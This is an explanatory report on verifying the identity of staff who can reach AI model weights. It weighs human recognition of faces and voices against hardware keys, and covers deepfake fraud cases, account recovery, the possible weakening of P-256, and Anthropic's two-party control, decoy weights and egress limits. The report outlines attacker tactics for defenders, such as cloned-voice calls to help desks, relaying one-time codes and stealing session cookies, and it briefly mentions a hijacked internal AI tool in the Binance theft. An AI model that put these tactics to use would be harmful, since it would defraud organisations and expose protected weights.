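Travel is the main burden of in-person identity checks. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 US states, more than 10% of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to their nearest Social Security office. In early 2025, the agency cut back identity proofing by telephone while it was closing offices. Protests led it to exempt applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the in-person rule. Offices can also be inaccessible. One interviewee had to say her Social Security number aloud in a waiting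 room because the terminal had no braille or raised buttons, and a companion had to read her the screen.

A public agency with millions of applicants can't make everyone travel, and probably needs remote checks, with a posted code or a referee as alternatives. An AI developer has far fewer people to check before it gives them access to model weights, and can pay for them to travel to an in-person check. It should also hand over the login device there. At its highest level, NIST requires either this or a new biometric comparison with the sample from the proofing session, so that nobody else can collect the device later.

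## Staff who identify colleagues by face or voice

Employees who lose a login device, even one their employer handed over in person, phone the help desk. The agent judges the caller's identity, often from a name, a few personal details and a voice. Relying on the voice makes this a biometric check, though few organisations would list it as one.

### A biometric system nobody has tested

Human recognition has the same parts as a biometric system. The template is the staff member's memory of a colleague, the sample is the voice on the line or the face on the screen, and the threshold is how much doubt the staff member will tolerate. But organisations rarely measure how often their staff accept the wrong person, and staff may remember a colleague's voice or face poorly or not at all.

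Help-desk agents can reset passwords and register new phones, but an agent may work for a contractor and never have spoken to the caller. The agent can then judge only whether the caller sounds like a plausible employee. An employee may know a senior executive's voice only from company videos and conference talks, and an attacker can use the same recordings to clone it. People in video meetings tend to treat the face and name in each window as proof of identity, although the participant may have typed the name. An interviewer hiring a remote worker may have only a photograph sent by the applicant to compare with the face on screen.

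The threshold at which staff reject a request as fake also shifts. As with voice detectors, the best threshold depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, but here the person deciding bears only some of that harm. An accountant who refuses a real request from the finance chief may be in trouble the same day. If the accountant obeys a fake one, which probably seemed unlikely, the company bears the loss. An attacker who claims high rank and a tight deadline makes refusing even riskier for the accountant, and a request for secrecy discourages the accountant from asking anyone else.

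### How often people accept a clone

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, came closest to measuring the error rates of human voice recognition. They played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners, who judged whether both came from the same speaker. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, but listeners did not recognise the speaker in 78% of the judgments. Listeners mistook two different real people for the same person in 26% of responses, and judged recordings of one person to be of different people in 31%.

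Those error rates are the human counterparts of the false match rate and the false non-match rate. The listeners' false match rate is 2,600 times what NIST allows for a biometric login, although Tang and Groh made the task hard by pairing speakers of the same gender, age group and accent. Listeners accepted a clone as its source speaker 59% of the time, and a second genuine recording of the speaker 69% of the time. Asking several people would not reliably expose a clone, because a majority of listeners judged the clone to be the real speaker in about 58% of the cloned pairs and listeners were evenly split on another 16%.

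Clones were more convincing in an earlier experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. The researchers did not tell their 304 listeners that some voices might be synthetic, which put them in the same position as someone answering the phone. The median listener accepted a clone as the real speaker in 83% of trials, and mistook two similar-sounding strangers for one person in 11%.

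A suspicious listener may instead ask whether the voice or face is real. Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 300 people. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 people on both voices and still photographs. For video, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed an estimated 118 volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking, and *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) describes a test with 195 participants. Guessing would score 50% in both right-hand columns.

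| Material | Study | People | Genuine ones recognised | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 56% | 51% |
| Voices | Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67% | 61% |
| Still faces | Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 74% | 57% |
| Silent video from new generators | Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | 76% | 53% |
| Deepfake video | *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 79% | 72% |

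In every row, people were better at recognising genuine material than at catching fakes. Ivory and colleagues attribute this partly to a habit of assuming that faces and voices are real. They suspect the habit is stronger outside the laboratory, because their participants knew that some of the material was synthetic. For voices, participants' confidence did not predict whether they were right.

The newest video fakes are harder to catch than older ones. Shykula and colleagues showed volunteers a mix of new clips and clips from two older collections. The volunteers caught 75% and 70% of the fakes from the older collections, and between 25% and 77% of those from the new generators, depending on the generator. The lowest figure came from a generator that animated the opening frame of a real video. The volunteers mistook genuine clips for fakes at nearly the same rate, 24%, so they probably saw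 nothing wrong with that generator's output.

In a smaller test, reported in *Can You Tell It's AI* (2026), 22 people listened to scam calls and correctly identified the voices as human or synthetic only 37.5% of the time. With so few people, this is weak evidence that listeners do worse than guessing, but the paper's analysis found they had almost no ability to tell the two apart.

Even the better scores are too low to be useful to a help desk. Suppose it takes 2,000 calls a month, one of them from an impostor with a cloned voice, and its agents do as well as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study. If the agents refused everyone who sounded synthetic, they would still accept the impostor 39% of the time. They would also turn away about 650 genuine employees a month, and would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

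### Training and familiarity

Training has so far done little to help people detect cloned voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues played labelled human and cloned speech to 30 people for about 12 minutes. Afterwards, the listeners' brains responded differently to the two kinds of speech, but they barely got better at telling them apart.

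Results for faces are better but depend on which fakes are used. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, gave people about five minutes of training in spotting flaws such as a misplaced tooth. Among ordinary participants, the untrained group spotted 31% of synthetic faces and the trained group 51%. When Gray and colleagues allowed for genuine faces wrongly rejected, the untrained group did worse than guessing and the trained group did about as well as guessing. Among super-recognisers, people with exceptional face recognition ability, the untrained group spotted 41% and the trained group 64%, and the trained group did better than chance.

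*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared general training with training on one image generator in 524 people. On single images from GPT-5, general training left accuracy at about 75%, while training on the flaws in GPT-5's images raised it from 82% to 94%. General training made people worse at judging images from another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. The benefits of training did not decline significantly among the 342 people who returned five months later. But an attacker can choose a generator that staff haven't trained on. The participants also judged invented faces in still pictures, which is easier to teach than spotting a moving copy of a colleague.

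Evidence on how well people detect fakes of someone they know is thin and mixed. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor correctly identified a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026), 24 people judged whether silent videos showed the person named, and accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. When the faces were familiar, they rejected only about 10% of genuine clips but still accepted many fakes. However, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* argues that people have robust memories of partners and close friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool them. Staff probably know the voice of a colleague from a weekly meeting better than a stranger's but less well than a close friend's.

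People who know someone may recognize an impostor more easily by what the impostor says than by how the impostor looks. In September 2024, US senator Ben Cardin took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. According to a Senate security notice, Cardin and his staff became suspicious because the caller behaved out of character and pressed for answers to politically charged questions.

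### The Arup fraud

The best-known fraud using synthetic colleagues cost Arup, a British engineering firm, about $25 million. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024, and Arup confirmed that May that it was the victim. An employee in the Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call in which the finance chief and several other people looked and sounded like colleagues. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

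The employee did look for confirmation, but got it in a meeting that the attackers had arranged. The only check was whether the people on the screen resembled colleagues, and the attackers had faked that resemblance. The number of participants probably made the deception more convincing, because several colleagues who agree with each other seem like independent witnesses, even though the same criminals controlled all of them.

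Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory before the first transfer would very likely have stopped the fraud. The employee's enquiry to head office exposed the fraud, but only after the money had gone. A second approver would have helped only if they had checked the request separately instead of joining the same call. Restricting the meeting to people signed in with company accounts could also have kept the impostors out, unless they had stolen accounts as well.

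Most of the Arup scheme was ordinary deception, with a false sender, a secret deal, an order from above and bank accounts ready to receive the money. Such fraud is common even without deepfakes. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $2.8 billion in losses in 2024 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect payments. At Arup, generative AI helped the attackers overcome the employee's doubts. According to police accounts at the time, they built the fakes from existing footage, and the figures on screen mostly gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee. An unexpected question might have exposed the fakes in 2024, but that test is weaker against fakes that can respond live.

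### Help desks, job interviews and the Binance theft

Attackers often get past a help desk without imitating anyone in particular. Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, suffered a damaging intrusion in 2023 and later sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for $380 million. Clorox alleges that agents gave a caller new passwords and reset the caller's extra login protections without checking who was calling. Cognizant replied that it provided only a narrow help-desk service and was not responsible for Clorox's security. If the allegation is true, a cloned voice would not have helped the attacker, because the agents weren't checking voices. A clone would matter at a company whose agents know their callers or whose software verifies voices.

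In hiring fraud, generative AI supplements other methods of deception. KnowBe4, a US security training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean posing as an American software engineer. Staff held four video interviews and confirmed that the applicant's face matched the photograph submitted with the application, but that photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 caught the new hire only when the company laptop began loading malicious software.

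Others have done the same on a large scale, using accomplices instead of deepfakes. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Live face-swapping is a newer method, which the FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean applicants were using in video interviews. Requiring new hires to collect their laptops in person, with identity documents, would have obstructed all of these schemes, though an applicant could still send a hired stand-in.

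The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved a job interview, but in that case the interview was fake. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports the company's account that the hackers used the interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

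A fake interviewer does not need to copy a particular face, because the engineer doesn't know what the recruiter looks like. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. Binance was right to act there, because a thief can use an engineer's stolen access however convincing the interview was.

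It is unclear how often criminals use synthetic faces and voices. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

### What the usual replies prove

The simplest way to check a suspicious request is to hang up and call back on a known number. If the person who answers confirms the request, it came from somebody who controls that phone line, however the original caller looked or sounded. The check works only if the number comes from a directory that the requester cannot edit. It fails if an attacker has persuaded the phone company to move the number to another phone. An attacker can also call while the real executive is on a flight, hoping that staff will act on the request without waiting for an answer.

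Call-backs work better for payment requests than for reports of lost devices, because a caller who claims to have lost a phone can say they are unable to answer it. The agent can ring the caller's manager instead, but the manager also has to recognise the caller by face or voice unless they meet in person. Account recovery rules therefore need a stronger check than a call.

Replying to the message or joining another meeting by the same link proves much less about who the colleague is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, point out that attackers can now imitate a person's face, voice and writing style together and keep up one false identity across several channels. Consistent messages on different channels may therefore all come from the same impostor.

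An impostor with a perfect clone of a colleague's voice or face still needs to know the code word. But people write code words down, and anyone on a team that shares one can leak it. If 50 people share a word and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that it leaks is about 39%. An impostor can also call one employee, ask for the word as a security check, and then use it on another. Asking a new question about something only the two people know avoids some of these problems. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive asked a caller who sounded like the chief executive which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. That worked because the two had talked about a book, but a help-desk agent has no earlier conversation with a stranger to ask about.

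Deepfake detectors in meeting software offer weaker proof, because a pass shows only that the software found no traces it recognises. Shykula and colleagues ran nine published detectors on their new videos. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored between 44% and 70% on the new videos, compared with 76% to 94% on an older collection. The best one had an equal error rate of 36% on the new videos. Retraining that detector on output from one new generator raised its average score from 76% to 82% on a subset of the videos, but retraining it on output from a different generator lowered the score.

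A meeting gives detection software more evidence than a silent five-second clip, including sound, the camera's behaviour and how people respond to each other. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) tests whether the direction of a person's gaze can expose a fake during a live two-person call. As with morphs, most alarms will be false if fakes are rare. A company where people appear in video meetings 10,000 times a day would get about 100 false alarms daily even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Staff might sensibly call back after an alarm, but the absence of an alarm doesn't justify skipping the call.

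Meeting in person works best for people who have worked together for years, because they are unlikely to mistake a stranger for a colleague. But a meeting only confirms who was in the room that day, and requests to reset an account or copy a file usually come weeks later and remotely.

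## Hardware keys in place of recognition

A hardware key is much harder to imitate than a face or a voice because it signs each login with a secret that never leaves the device. A passkey works the same way, but its secret may be stored in a phone, a laptop or a password manager. Both follow the FIDO2 and WebAuthn login standards, so one device can work with many services.

### How a key logs someone in

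When an employee registers a key with a site, the device makes a key pair for that site alone. It picks a random number d, the private key, and computes the public key:

Q = d × G

Here G is a fixed point on a published curve, and multiplying it by d means adding d copies of it together under the curve's rules of addition. Computing Q takes a fraction of a second, but recovering d from Q on P-256, a curve that many login keys use, takes about 2^128 steps with the best published method. The device keeps d secret and sends Q to the site, which stores it with the employee's account.

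At each login, the site sends a challenge, a fresh random number. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 64 random bits, so an attacker has about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing it. The browser adds the name of the site it is really connected to. The device checks its user by PIN or fingerprint, then signs a message that covers the challenge, the site's name and a flag recording whether the user passed. The site checks the signature against Q and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent. An attacker who records a login can't replay it, because the next challenge will be different.

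Now suppose an attacker can copy the employee's face and voice perfectly.

| Step | What the perfect copy gains |
|---|---|
| Registration | Everything, if staff register a new key for anyone who looks or sounds right. Nothing, if they need stronger proof |
| Challenge | Nothing, since anyone can ask the site for one |
| Check of the user | Use of the key, but only if the attacker also holds the device and the fake works on its sensor |
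| Signature | Nothing, because making one takes the private key |
| Verification | Nothing, because the site receives a signature and no picture or sound |

So the copy is useful only to someone who has stolen the device or can persuade staff to register another one.

### Why a fooled user gives nothing away

Many services send a one-time code by text message or show one in an app. An attacker with a cloned voice can easily get around this by calling an employee, posing as the IT department, asking for the code, and typing it into the real site before it expires. A fake login page can collect the code without a call. Temoshok and colleagues don't count any code that a person types in as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the connection on which the person meant to use it.

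A hardware key's signature is tied to the site that requests it. If the caller sends the employee to a look-alike site, the browser passes that site's name to the device. The device has no key for that name, so even an employee who believes the caller has no signature to hand over.

This method is called verifier name binding. An attacker who obtains a fraudulent certificate for the site's real name could get past it. Channel binding prevents this by having the device sign details of the particular encrypted connection, so the signature fails on any other connection. US government smart cards work this way. Temoshok and colleagues consider channel binding more secure but accept both.

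Phishing resistance protects the login and little else. A caller with a convincing voice can still ask the employee to log in to the real site and do something harmful there. The caller can also target the step that adds another device to the account. When the new device is on a different computer, the service issues a binding code, which the employee copies from one machine to the other. Temoshok and colleagues warn that an attacker may trick the employee into supplying that code or entering the attacker's code instead. They limit each code to a single use within ten minutes, which is long enough for a phone call.

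### What remains for the biometric to do

NIST allows biometrics in login only in a supporting role. These are its main rules.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Use a biometric only together with a physical device | Required |
| Always offer an alternative that isn't biometric | Required |
| Don't compare voices | Required |
| FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group | Required |
| FNMR below 5% | Recommended |
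| Liveness detection for faces | Required |
| Liveness detection for fingerprints and irises | Recommended |
| Accept fewer than 7% of fakes shown to the sensor | Recommended |
| Compare samples on the user's own device | Recommended |
| Slow down after 5 failures in a row, or 10 with adequate liveness detection | Required |
| Switch the biometric off after 50 failures in a row, or 100 with liveness detection | Required |

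Temoshok and colleagues describe two more weaknesses of biometrics. Liveness detection is only as good as the operator's trust in the sensor, and storing biometric data centrally creates new privacy risks.

A fingerprint reader can comply with the rules without any liveness detection. The rules also cover network logins but not entry to buildings, so a face reader on a data-centre door falls outside them.

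Under these rules, the biometric only unlocks a key that the person already holds. The owner can notice a missing key and report it, which nobody can do with a copied voice.

The fingerprint check makes it hard for a thief to unlock a stolen key with their own finger. If the sensor just meets the required FMR, the formula for repeated tries gives the thief about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success within five attempts. This estimate does not apply to a fake made from the owner's fingerprint.

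| What the thief tries | Tries | Chance of unlocking the key |
|---|---|---|
| Own finger, FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Own finger, FMR of 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Fake that the sensor accepts 1% of the time | 5 | 4.9% |
| Fake that the sensor accepts 7% of the time | 5 | 30% |
| Guesses at a random four-digit PIN | 10 | 0.1% |
| Guesses at a random six-digit PIN | 10 | 0.001% |

The rows for fakes assume that tries are independent. A fake that fails once will often fail again, so the figures are probably too high for a thief who reuses the same fake. They may be too low for a thief who improves the fake between tries.

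The limit of five tries is also the device maker's choice, and NIST allows up to 100 on a reader with liveness detection. After ten failures, such a reader has to wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, so a thief could use all 100 in about 45 minutes. An operator who wants a limit of five has to choose a device that enforces it.

NIST requires the ten-try limit on PINs and recommends six characters, with four as the minimum. People don't pick PINs at random, so the true risk from guessing is higher than in the table. Most keys with a fingerprint reader also accept a PIN. Using the fingerprint on such a key means the owner rarely types the PIN where somebody could watch, but it doesn't make the key harder to open by guessing, because a thief can try both.

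### The case for biometrics

A defender of biometrics would call the comparison with hardware keys unfair, because most people don't have one. They use a short password on several sites, or a code that a caller can persuade them to read out. A face can't be read out over the phone, and it can't be lost and need replacing as a key can. HSBC's fraud figures suggest that even voice checks stopped many criminals before cloning was easy, and the best passive liveness system in the US government's tests caught nearly all fakes while rejecting very few genuine users. A bank that replaced reused passwords with that system might well suffer less fraud.

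This argument is strong for a public service with millions of customers, and even critics of biometrics agree that it is stronger still where the matching happens on the customer's own phone. EPIC and ACLU (2023), two US civil liberties groups, urged NIST to move away from repeated remote collection of faces and proposed on-device checks or help from a person instead. They expected remote checks to become an arms race with generative AI, in which each new countermeasure shuts out more honest people. They cited a 2021 study in which deepfakes passed face recognition 85% to 95% of the time. That figure doesn't describe a modern system with liveness detection, but the voice and injection detectors described earlier have developed much as the two groups predicted.

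The argument is weaker for staff who can reach model weights, because their employer doesn't have to accept their preference. Chong (2026), in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, reports that OpenAI now requires members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to use hardware-backed passkeys when they log in to ChatGPT. Chong's company, Yubico, sells hardware keys and has an interest in promoting them, but the requirement shows that an organisation can insist on keys for outsiders too.

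### Knowing what kind of key it is

A service that requires hardware keys can use attestation to tell them from software that behaves like them. When the employee registers a device, the device can send a signed statement that describes, for example, who made it, how it protects its keys and how good its fingerprint sensor is. The service checks the signature and can refuse models it doesn't trust. Attestation doesn't show who is holding the device.

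Helme (2026), in *Passkeys Are Not a Trap*, answers a widely shared post that urged ordinary people to abandon passkeys for passwords and one-time codes, chiefly because of attestation. A site that can check what device someone owns could also block devices its operator dislikes, which is a fair worry for the public web. But returning to typed codes would bring back the risk that a caller relays them. Temoshok and colleagues recommend attestation for federal staff and contractors, but advise public services not to block a device merely for lacking it. An AI developer buying keys for its own staff is in the first setting, and attestation takes away nothing its staff would otherwise have had.

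Attestation matters most for synced passkeys. A phone maker or password manager can copy a passkey to all of a person's devices through its cloud service, so that they keep access to the account if they lose their phone. The private key has then left the hardware, and whoever gets into the cloud account may be able to load it onto a new device. If the cloud provider restores access after a phone call or a selfie check, passing that check can be enough to get into every site that relies on a synced passkey. NIST treats synced keys as exportable and bars them from its highest login level, which requires a key that can't be exported from its hardware. Synced passkeys are good enough for most people's email, but employers should require a key that can't leave its device for access to model weights.

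### When the key is lost

An employee who loses a hardware key can't sign anything, so the service has to fall back on some other proof of identity, such as recognition. An attacker can trigger the same fallback by posing as an employee who has lost a key.

Even NIST's rules allow fairly weak proof of identity for account recovery. The strictest rule applies only to people who proved their identity through NIST's on-site process. Their service must compare a new biometric sample with the one it took at that session. The rule doesn't itself require the service to take the new sample on site. An operator should add that condition, since a remote selfie would again be open to deepfakes. Everyone else can recover an account, even one protected by a hardware key, with two recovery codes obtained in different ways. One code might be on a sheet printed at enrolment, and the other might go by text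 message to the employee's phone or to a recovery contact, a friend or relative who passes it on.

The contact relies on recognising a voice, so an attacker can start the recovery, then call with a cloned voice and ask for the help the contact agreed to give. The attacker still needs the second code, but the contact was supposed to be one of two independent barriers.

Employers have better options than codes.

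| Way back in | What an impostor needs | Cost to an honest employee |
|---|---|---|
| Spare key, registered in advance | The spare itself, and its PIN or the owner's fingerprint | A second key, kept somewhere else |
| New key issued in person | To pass as the employee face to face | A journey, and perhaps days without access |
| Waiting period with notices to the owner | An owner who misses every notice | No access until the period ends |

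Spare keys prevent most account recoveries. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and each key has a 5% chance of going missing in a year. With one key each, about 50 people a year would need recovery. With two, if the losses are independent, two or three would. The number would be higher if people kept both keys in the same bag. Doubling the number of keys also doubles the number of thefts, but a stolen key gives an ordinary thief only the small chance of success calculated above, while each recovery lets a skilled impostor talk to someone who wants to help. NIST tells services to let people register several devices and to encourage them to register at least two.

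For the few employees who lose both keys, it is best to issue a new one in person, because the security officer can compare the visitor with the photograph that staff took on the employee's first day. A look-alike might still succeed, particularly at a large firm, so the officer should also ask a manager who works with the employee to come and confirm the visitor's identity.

A waiting period suits staff who can't travel. The service notifies the owner of the request and waits, say, three days before acting on it. If owners have a 90% chance of noticing such a message on any given day, the chance that one misses it for three days is 0.1%. But an attacker who has read about somebody's two-week trek can make the request then. NIST requires a notice after every recovery and at least two addresses to send it to, and for accounts at its highest level a letter as well. The second address matters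 because an attacker who has taken over the employee's email can delete the first notice. Managers will also want an exception for emergencies, but an attacker with a cloned voice can call and claim to have one.

Reporting a lost key should be much easier than regaining access after losing one. NIST lets a user report the loss with only a password or a backup device, and expects the service to disable the key promptly. Someone could file a false report to lock a user out for a day, but Temoshok and colleagues judge that leaving a stolen key active is usually worse.

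### After the login, and under pressure

A hardware key can't make up for a failed identity check at hiring, because it works equally well for an impostor who obtained it with a morphed passport.

A hardware key also doesn't protect a computer that already runs an attacker's software. The malware can't extract the private key, but it can wait until the employee logs in and then act from the same machine. Keys require a touch partly to keep malware from obtaining signatures by itself, but the malware can time its request for when the employee expects to touch the key.

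Often the attacker needs the machine only briefly. After a login, the site gives the browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, so that the employee doesn't have to sign in again on every page. The site normally treats anyone who presents the cookie as the employee, so an attacker who copies it to another computer bypasses the key, the PIN and the fingerprint. Access tokens, which let one program use a service on a person's behalf, can stay valid long after that person has stopped work.

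NIST recommends keeping sessions short, ending them when they are idle, and storing secrets where other code can't read them. With a newer technique, device-bound session credentials, the computer repeatedly proves that it holds a key tied to the session, so a copied cookie alone isn't enough to take over the session. A developer can also require a fresh signature for the few most important actions, such as exporting weights, even if the user has just logged in.

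An attacker can defeat the key more directly by threatening an engineer until the engineer unlocks it, and the signature looks the same as any other. A fingerprint is a little worse than a PIN here, because an attacker can press a sleeping or restrained person's finger onto the sensor. A key also can't stop an engineer from lending it willingly. Temoshok and colleagues say that their rules don't aim to prevent deliberate sharing and that few technical controls could. Any remedy for coercion or sharing has to involve a second person.

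### Can anyone forge the signatures?

All of this assumes that nobody can derive the private key from the public key. That assumption became doubtful in December 2026 for the elliptic curves most login keys use.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics chosen to resist quantum computers. Quantum computing was only part of the reason. AI companies had also disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, according to the NSA release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and leave NIST's post-quantum standards intact.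 They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

The suspected weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256. The NSA told operators to look out for every elliptic-curve signature except those on two larger curves, P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic libraries, concludes from this and other wording that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually endorses only one algorithm of each kind, so an omission doesn't prove a weakness. But other evidence supports Valsorda's conclusion. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, notes that the NSA allows legacy systems to keep using an old form of RSA, a different signature method, where they need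 it, but makes no such allowance for P-256. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting website certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that operational systems were exposed, but later said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken.

Nobody outside a small circle knows how badly P-256 is weakened. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) found no public paper that gives a figure. Petersson, while building the strongest possible case against hardware keys, cites an outside guess that a new attack might need between 2^64 and 2^85 operations. The table shows how much the width of that range matters, using a hypothetical attacker whose hardware can do a million billion curve operations a second.

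| Operations to find one private key | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2^128, the old estimate | About 10 million billion years |
| 2^85 | About 1,200 years |
| 2^64 | About five hours |

A login key is still safe in practice at the top of the guessed range, but a rich attacker could break one within hours at the bottom. Memory needs, or work that the attacker can reuse across many keys, could make the real cost higher or lower.

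The attacker would start from a public key, which sites have had little reason to hide. NIST requires sites to protect both public keys and shared secret keys against alteration, but only shared secret keys against disclosure. Petersson adds that public keys may appear in backups and logs, and that an attacker can derive candidates for one from a signature and its message. Once the attacker had the private key, they could sign a message with the flag set to show that the user passed the PIN or fingerprint check, so neither check would stop them. Until an operator replaces its keys, it should guard its list of public keys almost as carefully as a list of passwords.

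This doesn't make face and voice recognition a safer choice, since breaking a key may require an enormous computer and cloning a voice requires a recording. Petersson quotes Mozilla's cryptographers, who describe a possible threat that is "immediate but narrow" and concerns high-value targets. A company that stores frontier model weights should assume it is one of those targets.

### Replacing the keys

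NIST's main post-quantum signature standard is ML-DSA, and Valsorda sees no new reason to doubt it. AI has already weakened a possible alternative, HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was competing to become an additional NIST standard. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, a researcher working with the model Mythos Preview describes an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size, which generally reduces the work of breaking a scheme to about its square root. HAWK ceased to be a candidate on 29 July 2026, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Login keys didn't use HAWK, so nobody had to replace them. Valsorda also mentions a theoretical result, published on 1 December, about lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. It contains no practical attack, and Valsorda is somewhat reassured that the AI companies are studying lattices and have found nothing worse.

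Owners can't update their hardware keys. Petersson explains that Yubico permanently installs the software on its YubiKeys at the factory. When researchers found a flaw in the keys' security chip in 2024, customers who wanted a full repair had to buy new ones. Customers who want post-quantum protection will also have to buy new keys, because Yubico's post-quantum key needs a different chip.

P-384 is a possible stopgap. YubiKeys with firmware 5.6 or later support it for login, but the site decides which algorithms it accepts, so an employer that runs its own login service can require P-384 while a customer usually can't. Valsorda thinks P-384 might be fine for the moment but warns that attacks only improve. A company with older keys would have to replace them once for P-384 and again for ML-DSA, so it may do better to restrict access more tightly and wait for ML-DSA keys.

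Before the discoveries became public, the White House budget office had already told federal agencies to speed up their migration, in a June memo titled *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, and critical ones earlier, instead of several years from now. Post-quantum login is now a current task rather than a later one. Valsorda would still put encryption first, because spies can record traffic today and decrypt it later, whereas attackers can't use a forged login until they can make one.

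Replacing the keys gives impostors an opportunity, because every employee will need to register a new device within a few months and impostors can try to register theirs at the same time. NIST's rules guard against this by requiring an employee to log in with the existing key before adding one of the same strength. That works only while nobody can forge the old key's signature. A developer that waits until somebody publishes an attack on P-256 would have to identify its whole staff again, in person.

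## Access to model weights and compute

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires every employee who asks for access to its model weights to have a hardware key and meet other conditions, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model could help to that degree.

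### How an employee reaches the weights

The employee logs in with the physical key and gives a justification. A second person must authorise the request when it comes in, and the permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic calls this two-party control. The idea goes back to its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, which compared it with vaults that only two people with two keys can open. The post recommended this control for all systems involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying frontier models, and argued that even small laboratories could manage it.

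Under this design, nobody has standing access to the weights. Suppose 50 engineers sometimes need the weights, and each has permission for four hours a month. If all 50 had standing access instead, a thief who took over any one account could start copying immediately. With expiring permissions, the chance that a particular account has access at a random moment is 4 in 730, or about one in 180. If the account doesn't have access, the thief must either wait for the engineer's next permission, which malware on a laptop can do, or make a request that a second person will see.

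An impostor with a perfect copy of an engineer's voice can't make that request, because it requires the engineer's key. But the impostor can phone the engineer in the voice of the head of research and ask for a copy of the weights by the evening. The engineer then makes the request in good faith, with a real key, and the approver sees a colleague with a plausible reason. Only the approver can stop this, and only by checking the reason with someone other than the engineer.

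Software enforces two-party control, so an attacker could also try to change that software's code. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security software and puts designated teams in charge of critical parts. Engineers must also sign their changes cryptographically, so a change that someone requests by phone still needs a real engineer's key.

Some of the other controls do not depend on identity. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of safety policy changes includes a plan to install fake model weights as decoys (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any access is a warning, even if the intruder convincingly impersonates a member of staff. By May 2025 the company listed decoys among the measures it used, but did not specify fake weights.

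### Why a limit on outgoing data survives a forged identity

Another Anthropic control, which the company describes as more unusual and experimental, limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up far more space than the code and documents that staff normally send out, so stealing them takes much more bandwidth than ordinary work does.

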